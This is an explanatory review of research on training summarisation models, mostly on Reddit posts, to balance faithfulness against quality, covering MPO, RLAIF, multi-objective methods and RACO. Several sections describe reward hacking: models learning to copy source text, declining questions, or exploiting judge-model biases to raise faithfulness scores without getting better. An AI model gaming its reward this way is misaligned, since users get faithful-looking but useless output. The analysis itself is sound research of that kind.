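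Quality didn't clearly rise or fall. GPT-3.5 chose MPO's beam-search summaries over the supervised model's 59% of the time, but over the DPO model's only 47% of the time. Ten students also compared MPO with DPO on 100 posts and preferred MPO on 51. The researchers had picked 50 posts where MPO's summary had a clearly higher AlignScore and 50 where DPO's did, so the 51% doesn't estimate how often people would prefer MPO in general. The students found a consistency problem only in the MPO summary in 29 cases and only in the DPO summary in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

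MPO gives the model no score to exploit, but the model can still drift towards copying, because beam-search summaries already copy a little. The researchers repeated the training for three rounds, each time using the latest model's beam-search summaries as the winners. Faithfulness and copying both rose. By the third round, the summary of a post from someone who hopes to become an anaesthetist began with the post's title, "Any doctors or med students lurking?" Stopping after one round limits the copying, and the main results come from a single round.

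### Feedback from a language model

People often overlook factual errors, so training on a language model's preferences might produce more faithful summaries than training on human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Reddit posts. One summariser learned from OpenAI's human comparisons, and the other from the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, between pairs of summaries from the same dataset. Both were trained for overall quality, with accuracy as one consideration, rather than for faithfulness alone. A short copied sentence would have done badly on coverage, and both summarisers also had a KL penalty.

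Human raters preferred the AI-feedback summaries to those of a supervised model 71% of the time and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time. They were evenly split between the AI-feedback and human-feedback summaries.

Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-feedback model sometimes made up plausible details where the AI-feedback model didn't. In one case, the human-feedback model gave the poster's age as 20, which the post neither states nor implies. The AI-feedback summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. Several also ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had asked no such question. That is also an unsupported addition, so the examples don't all favour AI feedback.

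People then ranked summaries of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote each one. The differences were not statistically significant. A sample of 70 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference, but the study gives no good reason to think either kind of feedback leads to fewer hallucinations.

### Later training on Reddit posts and other summaries

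The clearest evidence that training for faithfulness alone can reduce the quality of Reddit summaries comes from *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. It uses DPO on pairs of very similar summaries, so that the preferred summary differs from the rejected one in little besides faithfulness. The researchers score each pair with two automatic measures, one of them SummaC, and discard the pair if the measures disagree. This makes it harder for a model to gain from a change in length or style, but SummaC's bias towards copied text remains a concern, and the results don't include a measure of copying.

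The table gives AlignScores on Reddit posts, followed by how often a small version of ChatGPT preferred the faithfulness-trained summaries overall. "Human feedback" means training on OpenAI's comparisons.

| Model | AlignScore before | After faithfulness training | After human feedback | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 47% | 40% |
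| GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | 81.5 | 47% | 43% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 89.1 | 90.9 | – | 41% | – |

Faithfulness rose for every model, but ChatGPT preferred the alternatives. With 500 posts per comparison, a win rate of 47% could be due to chance, but those of 43% or less probably aren't. In its explanations, ChatGPT mostly praised the winning summaries for their detail, while the faithfulness-trained models had learned to leave details out. Some of the extra details may have been unsupported, so part of the measured loss of quality could come from ChatGPT favoring summaries with invented details.

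The paper also reports that its method beats MPO, by a wide margin for LLaMA-3.2. But its MPO baseline was trained on pairs of very similar summaries, the kind that had already caused problems in 2024, so the comparison is unfair to MPO.

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) found no such drawback. It used reference summaries as winners and made the losers by adding errors to copies of them, keeping the style similar. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, swapping names and other entities didn't help. Faithfulness was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for supervised fine-tuning alone. It reached 0.77 when the losers also contained a small amount of ungrounded information. This is a good sign for training against invented motives, which are also additions. Completeness, relevance and fluency hardly changed. At 7 billion parameters, however, faithfulness was 0.96 with or without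 DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

Training for other criteria as well as faithfulness can also prevent a loss of quality. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) chose training pairs by averaging scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In automatic evaluation, Llama3-8B's faithfulness rose from 0.86 to 0.93, its completeness from 0.58 to 0.61, and its conciseness from 0.45 to 0.66.

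### When the KL penalty isn't enough

The most thorough study of copying as a shortcut is about answering questions from supplied passages, a task close to summarisation. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used the share of supported sentences as the reward. If ρ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, the reward is

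$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, the passages did not support 12.2% of model-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. Copying half the sentences instead of none would therefore raise the reward from 87.8% to about 93% without making the model's own writing more reliable.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, with and without the usual protections:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct short answers included |
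|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model declined more questions and wrote less informative answers. A summariser can't easily decline, but it could write something like "I'm having a problem with my roommate", which is faithful but useless. This makes the encouraging 2023 results look less general, since Roit and colleagues also relied on a KL penalty. Their Reddit summaries kept nearly all their length, though, which suggests the problem was milder there.

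Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and it adds something to the question. Across four models and five test sets, the typical error rate in self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the answers about as good as before training. At least for this task, the earlier loss of quality therefore came largely from the reward and wasn't an unavoidable result of training for faithfulness.

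Nobody seems to have tried this reward on Reddit summaries. It would give summary A no credit, because A is copied. Summary C is in new words but adds a lot that isn't in the post, so it would earn credit unless the checker detected that the poster never says why her roommate has withdrawn.

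## 2024 and 2025: weighting a quality score against a faithfulness score

Summarisers trained only for faithfulness tend to leave out useful details, and a quality judge may reward invented ones. One compromise is to train on both scores and let the developer choose how much each counts. Researchers have several ways of doing this and often test them on Reddit summaries. The quality score comes from the GPT-2 or DeBERTa judge, and the faithfulness score comes from the BART judge.

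### Four ways to apply the weights

The most direct method is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), which adds the two scores together before training. The reward for a summary is

$$R(x,y) = w_q\,r_q(x,y) + w_f\,r_f(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r_q and r_f are the quality and faithfulness scores. Every new weighting needs a new training run. In a chatbot experiment by Yang and colleagues, five weightings took 1,477 hours of processor time.

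Rewarded Soups, from Rame and colleagues, needs only two runs. One trains a specialist on quality alone and the other trains a specialist on faithfulness alone, starting from the same model. A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, so the developer can average the two lists:

$$\theta = w_q\,\theta_q + w_f\,\theta_f$$

Averaging two neural networks works surprisingly well if both have stayed close to their shared starting point. Rame and colleagues show eleven readable summaries of a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, with the weight moving from completeness to faithfulness. The first mentions the UN, the US embassy and no-go zones, while the last has nine words and says that vigilante violence has caused "widespread panic and death".

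On Reddit posts, the researchers compared the Pareto fronts from Rewarded Soups and MORLHF by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point. The area was 1.176 for Rewarded Soups and 1.186 for MORLHF, and smaller is better, so Rewarded Soups did about as well with less compute. The researchers expect it to do worse when the two scores conflict strongly, because the parameters of the models trained on each score will then be further apart.

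Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from Yang and colleagues, trains one model for all weightings and uses no reinforcement learning:

1. Score every example summary with both judges, then rescale each judge's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Write the two scores into the prompt after the post, and fine-tune the model to produce the summary that earned them.
3. Optionally, ask the model for high-scoring summaries of more posts, score the results, discard those in the bottom 70% on both criteria, and fine-tune again.
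4. To get a new summary, write the desired scores into the prompt.

The loss in step 2 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the scores as extra input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi\big(y \mid x,\, r_q(x,y),\, r_f(x,y)\big)\right]$$

The model can learn from bad summaries as well as good ones, because the prompt includes their low scores. A formula then turns the developer's weights into target scores. With two criteria, the target for criterion i is

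$$t_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 0.5 \\ r_i^{\min} + 2w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The rescaled targets run from about −4 to 4, so a weight of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on faithfulness becomes a quality target of 4 and a faithfulness target of 0.8. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, which may be impossible to achieve.

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. It also uses two specialists, but combines them while they write. At each step, both specialists give a probability to every possible next token s. MOD raises each probability to its weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product:

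$$\arg\max_{s}\; \pi_q(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_q}\; \pi_f(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_f}$$

where y_{<t} is the summary so far. Suppose a summary of the invented roommate post has reached "My roommate has been eating in her room". The quality specialist gives "because" a probability of 0.6 and a full stop 0.2, while the faithfulness specialist gives them 0.05 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are 0.17 for "because" and 0.37 for the full stop, so the sentence ends there. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, they are 0.37 and 0.26, and the summary goes on to give a reason.

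This rule follows from the KL-penalised reward. The best possible model for a single score r_i is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x,y)/β). Because the weights add up to one, multiplying two such models gives

$$\pi_q(y\mid x)^{w_q}\,\pi_f(y\mid x)^{w_f} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_q r_q(x,y) + w_f r_f(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is also the best possible model for the MORLHF reward. In principle, two specialists are therefore enough to get the result of a separate MORLHF run at any weighting. But the equation holds for whole summaries and perfectly trained specialists. Choosing one token at a time is a shortcut, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the results worse.

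| Method | What it combines | Models trained for eleven weightings | Models that run for each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Scores, before training | 11 | 1 |
| Rewarded Soups | Parameters, after training | 2 | 1 |
| RiC | Target scores, in the prompt | 1 | 1 |
| MOD | Probabilities, during writing | 2 | 2 |

Shi and colleagues also prove that the best model for a given weighting need not lie on the line between the two specialists' parameters, so Rewarded Soups is not guaranteed to find it. They demonstrate the problem by reversing the signs of two sets of parameters in one specialist. The model multiplies these parameters together, so the changes cancel out and its text stays the same. But averaging its parameters with the other specialist's now works noticeably worse, while MOD is unaffected because it uses only the probabilities.

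### Why no weighting picks summary B

MORLHF and MOD aim for the highest weighted sum, and Rewarded Soups approximates it. Maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a good compromise. Suppose the judges give the three summaries of the roommate post these scores for quality and faithfulness: A (0.2, 1.0), B (0.5, 0.6) and C (1.0, 0.1). B deserves a faithfulness score above 0.6, since the post supports everything in it, but a judge that misreads paraphrases could easily score it that low.

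| Weight on quality | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.575 | 0.325 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.550 | A |
| 0.53 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.577 | C |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.775 | C |

B beats A only if the weight on quality is above 0.57, and it beats C only if that weight is below 0.5, so B never ranks first. Yet B is Pareto optimal among the three, since neither A nor C is better on both criteria, and it is the summary most people would want. A weighted sum can't rank B first because, on a plot of the two scores, B lies just below the straight line from A to C.

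In theory, a model can close this gap by mixing A and C. If it writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, it averages 0.52 for quality and 0.64 for faithfulness, which beats B on both. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of this fact in a proof, where the average scores that all possible models can reach form a convex set, so its edge has no dents.

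This is little help to someone who reads a single summary, which will be either nearly useless or misleading. Published fronts show averages over many posts, often 2,000, so a model that writes many summaries like A and C and few like B could produce a smooth front.

The KL penalty reduces the problem because it stops the model from always writing the top-scoring summary. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. With equal weights and β at 0.2, the best model would still write B about 30% of the time. But real judges' scores often range over several points, so the same penalty has less effect.

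Another option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a summary only on the criterion where it falls furthest short of the target. If the target is 1 on both criteria and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, so B ranks first. Li and colleagues use this rule to train part of their system, and report that weighted sums often pushed models towards the ends of the front. However, they apply the rule to average scores, and the 60–40 mix of A and C has a largest average shortfall of 0.48, less than B's 0.5. To favour B, a developer would have to apply the rule to each summary separately.

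### Weights depend on the scale of the scores

Equal weights may not give quality and faithfulness equal influence, because the two scores can be on different scales. Multiplying every faithfulness score by five would not change how the summaries rank on either criterion, but C would then need a quality weight of more than 0.85 to win, instead of about 0.53. This is a risk with the BART judge because its "Faithful" score has no upper limit.

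Rescaling the scores, as RiC does, puts them in comparable units, but it can't show that one standard deviation of faithfulness matters as much to a reader as one standard deviation of quality.

Parameter averaging has a similar problem. Rame and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each score falls with the squared distance from its specialist's parameters, at a rate η_i. The best share for each specialist is then proportional to w_i η_i, where w_i is the weight the developer gives that score. If the faithfulness score falls three times as steeply as the quality score and the developer weights them equally, the best average is 75% faithfulness specialist and 25% quality specialist.

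### Faithfulness fell after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues compared RiC, MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used 14,900 Reddit posts with summaries, then had each model summarise 2,000 test posts in at most 48 tokens. They paired the BART judge with the GPT-2 judge, then with the DeBERTa judge, and plotted the average scores but did not list the values.

The base model scored high on faithfulness but low with both quality judges. Fine-tuning it on summaries that people preferred raised its quality scores and lowered its faithfulness score. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both started from the fine-tuned model, and neither was good at raising faithfulness again. RiC started from the base model and achieved clearly better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness with both quality judges.

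Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget how to write faithful summaries, and that the scores in RiC's prompts restore this ability. This would explain why the methods that started from the fine-tuned model did worse. But RiC also fine-tunes the base model on Reddit summaries, for the same 20,000 steps and with the same initial learning rate. If that much training erased the ability, RiC should have lost it too.

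RiC had an extra stage of training on its own high-scoring summaries, but only in the test with the GPT-2 judge. In the test with the DeBERTa judge, it still beat the other methods without that stage.

Imitation is a better explanation. Some Reddit summaries include details that aren't in the post, such as the 18-year-old's "due to exams". A model that trains on these examples without labels will learn to add such details. RiC's training data includes each example's faithfulness score, so the model can learn which summaries stick to the post, and a developer can then ask for that kind. The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has counted the unsupported claims in the summaries used for this fine-tuning. Labellers considered accuracy when choosing between summaries, so such claims may be fairly rare.

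The base model's high faithfulness score could also come from copying. A model with no training in summarisation may repeat parts of the post, which the BART judge would score highly and the quality judges would score poorly. Fine-tuning would then lower the faithfulness score by teaching the model to use its own words, even if the fine-tuned model made few real mistakes. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, though, GPT-2 without further training rarely copied, and most of its summaries were inaccurate. Llama-2 is a much stronger model, so it may behave differently, but Yang and colleagues don't report how much it copied.

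Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would fine-tune the base model for just as long on summaries that people had checked for faithfulness. If the score still fell, forgetting would become much more plausible. The second would compare the base and fine-tuned models with the faithfulness curve that Ladhak and colleagues devised in 2021, which shows how much faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copying. Until then, imitation seems the most likely main cause, though copying perhaps contributes.

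The KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model is enough to explain why MORLHF and Rewarded Soups failed to recover the lost faithfulness, without any of these other explanations. Both methods had this penalty, so they would have had trouble returning to the base model's behaviour even if the ability to write faithful summaries was intact.

A technical fault makes the scores harder to interpret. According to *RiC*, YangRui2015's code repository for the experiment, the researchers later added an end-of-text marker to the training data because models weren't ending their output. If the published results came from the earlier code, a fine-tuned model may have finished its summary and kept writing until it reached 48 tokens. Any unsupported claims in those extra words would lower its faithfulness score.

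### Multi-objective decoding on Reddit posts

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the same Reddit data, then trained one model with the GPT-2 judge and another with the BART judge. They tried eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1. MOD generally produced a better Pareto front than either Rewarded Soups or MORLHF.

The advantage over MORLHF is odd, because in theory the two methods have the same best possible model. Most likely, the MORLHF runs didn't reach it, or the difference is partly chance. Shi and colleagues don't report repeated runs on the Reddit data.

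They also warn that higher scores don't prove a method is better, since a model can learn to exploit a judge. So they print some examples, including four summaries of one Reddit post. The poster has just moved in with April, who has been seeing a man called Greg for three months and is turning down other dates. The poster has found Greg on a dating app and doesn't know whether to tell her. The last two summaries in the table were produced with equal weights on quality and faithfulness.

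| Source of the summary | Who is on the dating app | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Quality specialist | The housemate (wrong) | Stops mid-sentence |
| Faithfulness specialist | The housemate's boyfriend (right) | Stops mid-word |
| MOD | The housemate (wrong) | Adds "a potential gold digger" |
| Rewarded Soups | The housemate (wrong) | Has the housemate asking someone out |

Only the faithfulness specialist got the story right. It stayed close to the poster's wording, as in "I don't know their relationship dynamic", though calling Greg a boyfriend was a mild inference. Its opening words, about having just moved into a new apartment, took up space that a better summary would have given to the main problem.

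MOD's summary is the worst of the four. It includes a gold digger, although there is nothing about money in the post and no gold digger in either specialist's summary. MOD can produce a phrase that neither specialist would have produced alone, because each choice of token changes which tokens both are likely to generate next. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a method with a good position on the front can still produce a bad summary.

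### Hierarchical experts

Li and colleagues also start from separate specialists, but combine them in a more flexible way. They subtract the original model's parameters from each specialist's and compress the difference into a small add-on, which they call an expert. For two criteria, they merge the specialists to make a third expert for equal weights. They then train a router, a tiny network that decides how much to use each expert. For an input h, a layer of the combined model computes

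$$o = Wh + \sum_i \omega_i\, B_i A_i h$$

where W holds the layer's original parameters, B_i A_i is expert i's add-on, and ω_i is its share. With only the two specialists' experts and fixed shares, this would be close to Rewarded Soups. The router can change the shares from one layer to the next and from one input to another, so it could rely more on the faithfulness expert for some posts than for others.

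The system also takes little compute. With three criteria, it took about 1.2 times as long to run as a single model, while MOD took about 3.1 times as long. Training it updated 8 million parameters, compared with 640 million for RiC.

Li and colleagues ran seven tests on Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, each with two scores. Their method produced better fronts than Rewarded Soups and MOD in all seven tests, and better fronts than RiC in five. They treat MORLHF as the theoretical upper limit, which their method approaches. But RiC and MOD had both beaten MORLHF on Reddit summaries in the earlier experiments, so an actual MORLHF run is evidently not an upper limit. The ranking of these methods seems to depend a good deal on how well each group trained them.

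They state only one margin for Reddit summaries, an improvement over RiC of 2 points with the GPT-2 judge and 0.8 points with the DeBERTa judge. Both judges measure quality, so the result doesn't show whether faithfulness improved. It may also reflect a known weakness of RiC. Yang and colleagues found that RiC produced no clear front when two scores tended to rise together, and these two probably do, since both judges were trained on OpenAI's comparisons.

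Li and colleagues used all three Reddit scores at once in only one test, where a single model had to handle summaries, maths and two chatbot tasks. They averaged the three scores on a scale where the base model gets 0% and the specialists get 100%. Their system had a higher average than Rewarded Soups and MOD. But two of the three scores measure quality, so faithfulness counts for only a third of the average. A summariser that gained 20 points on each quality score and lost 30 on faithfulness would still raise its average by about 3 points.

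## February 2026: training on pairs where quality and faithfulness disagree

The methods of 2024 and 2025 all relied on scores from judge models. DPO can instead train directly on pairs marked for quality and pairs marked for faithfulness, with no reward model scoring anything along the way. Chen and colleagues took this approach in February 2026 with a method called RACO, short for Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built the BART judge in 2021.)

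"Reward-free" describes only the training. A person or a model still has to decide which summary in each pair is more faithful, and if a judge model does it, its mistakes end up in the labels.

### One pair, two winners

Take again the pair from the invented roommate post on which the quality label picks C and the faithfulness label picks B. Write m for how far training has moved the model towards C:

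$$m = \log\frac{\pi(C\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

The weighted DPO loss on this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -w_q \log\sigma(\beta m) - w_f \log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Since the weights add up to one, its slope simplifies to

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = \beta\,\big(\sigma(\beta m) - w_q\big)$$

The loss curves upwards everywhere, so its lowest point is where the slope is zero, at σ(βm) = w_q. Raising m always lowers the quality loss and raises the faithfulness loss, so no update can improve both on this pair. The weights only determine the value of m at which the model stops.

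A moderate weight can still have an extreme effect. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the loss is lowest at βm = log 4. If β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds of the model writing C instead of B are then 4¹⁰ (about a million) times what they were at the start. Training normally stops well before that, but it still moves the model toward C.

The labels also don't record how much better the winner is. This pair would affect training the same way whether C had invented one motive or the whole story.

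Researchers on multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks, call this situation gradient conflict. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) defines it using the angle between two gradients, which are the lists of parameter changes that would raise each loss fastest. If the cosine of the angle is negative, the small step that lowers one loss fastest raises the other. For B and C, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine is −1.

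The conflict is usually less extreme in a batch of many posts. The two gradients may conflict without being exact opposites. If so, some direction between them lowers both losses, even though following either gradient alone would not. The weighted sum can miss that direction, and RACO is an attempt to find it.

### Earlier ways of combining the pairs

The simplest method is to add the two DPO losses with their weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this DPO loss weighting and use it as a baseline for their own method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). MODPO trains on the pairs for one criterion and uses a reward model for the other. With quality pairs and a faithfulness reward r_f, its loss is

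$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta m}{w_q} - \frac{w_f}{w_q}\big(r_f(x,y^+) - r_f(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

where m is now the shift towards the quality winner y⁺. Unlike plain labels, the reward takes account of how unfaithful a summary is. Suppose C is one point better than B on the underlying quality score and two points worse on faithfulness. With equal weights, the best value of βm is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so training moves the model towards B. If C were four points worse on faithfulness, the shift would be three times as large. DPO loss weighting would treat both cases the same.

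In theory, MODPO and reinforcement learning on the weighted scores have the same best model. Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on chatbot safety and on long answers to questions, including one test that weighed human preference against factuality. It matched or beat the earlier methods with about a third of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. Zhou and colleagues train the reward model once and reuse it for different weightings, although each weighting needs its own language model. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they object that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weightings.

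*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a reward model nor the frozen starting model that DPO uses for comparison. It replaces DPO's log ratios with the average log-probability per token of each text, and the prompt names the criterion that the model should attend to. AMoPO draws the weights for the criteria at random from a distribution based on the model's own token probabilities. A criterion therefore tends to count for more when the model is more confident under that criterion's prompt, although this confidence is a poor guide to how much a reader cares about faithfulness.

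AMoPO's published loss also uses the same winner for every criterion, so it can't represent a disagreement like the one over B and C. Liu and colleagues designed the weighting to be replaceable, and Chen and colleagues presumably replaced it, since they plot AMoPO's results for fixed weights. They must also have given each criterion its own winner.

### How RACO changes the update

RACO adapts a method from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), known as CAGrad. CAGrad lowers the average loss of several tasks, but adjusts each step to help whichever task would improve least. RACO replaces the plain average with the developer's weights and adds a limit on the adjustment. With two criteria, each training step goes as follows:

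1. Take a batch of posts, and compute the gradient of the quality loss, g_q, and of the faithfulness loss, g_f.
2. Combine them into g₀ = w_q g_q + w_f g_f. DPO loss weighting would use this as the update.
3. Find the correction. It is a mixture G_p = p_q g_q + p_f g_f, whose shares p_q and p_f add up to one and minimise

$$G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$$

4. Clip each share so that it is no larger than the developer's weight: p̃_q = min(p_q, w_q) and p̃_f = min(p_f, w_f).
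5. Form the clipped mixture G̃ = p̃_q g_q + p̃_f g_f, and move the parameters against

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G}{\lVert\tilde G\rVert}$$

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction relative to the weighted gradient. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for both models in their Reddit experiments. Step 3 takes little compute because, with two criteria, the shares come from a quadratic equation.

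Clipping is the new part. Without it, CAGrad can put most of the correction on a criterion to which the developer gave very little weight. Step 5 rescales the mixture after clipping, so only the ratio of the clipped shares matters. A criterion can therefore still count for more than its assigned weight, although Chen and colleagues write that clipping prevents this. In an example below, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95 and the clipped shares are 0.05 and 0.31, which gives the first criterion 14% of the correction. If CAGrad puts the whole correction on one criterion, clipping doesn't change the correction's direction.

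On the B and C pair alone, RACO moves the model in the same direction as DPO loss weighting, but more slowly. The correction that most helps the losing criterion points directly opposite the weighted gradient g₀, so the update becomes (1 − c)g₀. With c at 0.4, the model moves at 60% of the speed.

### An example with two prompts

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem of two prompts, each with two responses. The two criteria disagree about both prompts. The minor criterion has a weight of 0.05 and the major one 0.95. The last row of the table follows from the formula for a conflicting pair and isn't in their paper. Under that formula, the weighted loss is lowest when the implied preference for the major criterion's choice is 95% on both prompts.

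| Method | Minor criterion's loss | Major criterion's loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Lowest possible weighted loss | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

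After one step, only unclipped CAGrad has lowered both losses. This was possible even though the criteria disagree on every prompt, because the model started out neutral on the first prompt but with an 88% implied preference for the major criterion's choice on the second. CAGrad moved it slightly towards the major criterion's choice on the first prompt and slightly away from it on the second. On each prompt, one criterion's loss fell and the other's rose, but both criteria's average losses fell.

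A summarization model could likewise improve the average quality and faithfulness of its summaries by writing something more like C for one post and more like B for another, without learning to write a summary that is both high-quality and faithful.

RACO behaves differently from CAGrad here. After one step, it does worse on the minor criterion than the plain weighted gradient does. The clipped correction points almost the same way as the weighted gradient (the cosine is 0.98), so adding it mostly makes the step longer. The longer step explains most of RACO's fast start, and a larger step size would have sped up plain gradient descent about as much. By the hundredth step, plain gradient descent has the lowest weighted loss of the three.

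### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In one of their two theorems, Chen and colleagues prove that when there are two criteria and clipping changes the correction's direction, the guaranteed drop in the weighted loss per step is larger with clipping than with unclipped CAGrad. The theorem doesn't compare RACO with the plain weighted gradient.

The other theorem is about where training ends up. If the step size η is small enough, then over T steps

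$$s_T^2 \le \frac{2L_0}{(1-c^2)\,\eta T}$$

Here s_T is the smallest slope of the weighted loss during those steps, and L₀ is the weighted loss at the start. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so any point that RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the slope is zero. This point is also Pareto critical, meaning that no small change improves both criteria.

But this is the same weighted loss that DPO loss weighting minimises. Setting c to zero turns RACO into DPO loss weighting and makes the bound tightest. In the toy problem, the weighted loss has only one critical point, so all the methods would eventually reach the values in the bottom row of the table. RACO does less harm to the minor criterion after 100 steps (2.19 against 2.87) only because it hasn't converged yet.

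A language model's loss has many critical points, and developers stop training long before reaching one. RACO could therefore reach a better trade-off than DPO loss weighting in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes gradients over the whole dataset, while real training uses small batches, and that it doesn't cover how well the results carry over to new posts.

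### Quality against conciseness

The Reddit experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models already trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues ran two tests on them, and only one involved faithfulness.

The better-documented test compared quality with conciseness. The quality winner was the summary that OpenAI's labellers had preferred, and the conciseness winner was the shorter one. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the two labels conflicted fully, meaning that the labellers had preferred the longer summary. Two unrelated labels would conflict about half the time, and the labellers' known preference for longer summaries could explain the excess.

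The researchers trained models with quality weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, then tested them on 2,000 held-out pairs. They measured how strongly each model favoured the winning summary:

$$m_{\text{qual}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+_{\text{qual}}\mid x) - \log\pi(y^-_{\text{qual}}\mid x)\big)\big]$$

with a matching formula for conciseness. RACO had the outermost Pareto front for both models. With a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama, all three methods improved the quality measure but only RACO also improved conciseness. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way RACO resolves conflicts between gradients.

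The measure itself suggests a different reading. On a fully conflicting pair, the quality winner is the conciseness loser, so the two values always add up to one. Whatever one criterion gains there, the other loses. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict as well, the averages satisfy

$$m_{\text{qual}} + m_{\text{conc}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,a$$

where a is the average on the other 40%, where the shorter summary is also the better one. A model that beats another on both measures must therefore have a higher a. So RACO's advantage came from learning the pairs where the criteria agree. That may still be a real benefit, because conflicting pairs could interfere with learning the others, but it isn't evidence that RACO found a better compromise on the conflicting ones.

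These numbers also measure the probability a model assigns to existing summaries, and the model may write something quite different. Chen and colleagues used the same measure to test clipping, which helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and made little difference at 0.5. They also found that a larger correction constant improved quality slightly but made the model wordier.

### Quality against faithfulness

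In the second test, each trained model summarised 2,000 Reddit posts. The GPT-2 judge scored the summaries for quality and the BART judge for faithfulness. RACO again had a better front than DPO loss weighting and AMoPO on both Qwen and Llama, and its advantage was largest at unequal weights such as 0.2 and 0.8. These results appear only in a plot, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how they decided which summary in each training pair to label as more faithful. They write that they followed previous work, and cite the 2024 experiments with multi-objective decoding. But those experiments used reinforcement learning on the judges' scores to train their Reddit summarisers, so they had no faithfulness labels to reuse. OpenAI's comparisons don't have such labels either, because they record only which summary a labeller preferred.

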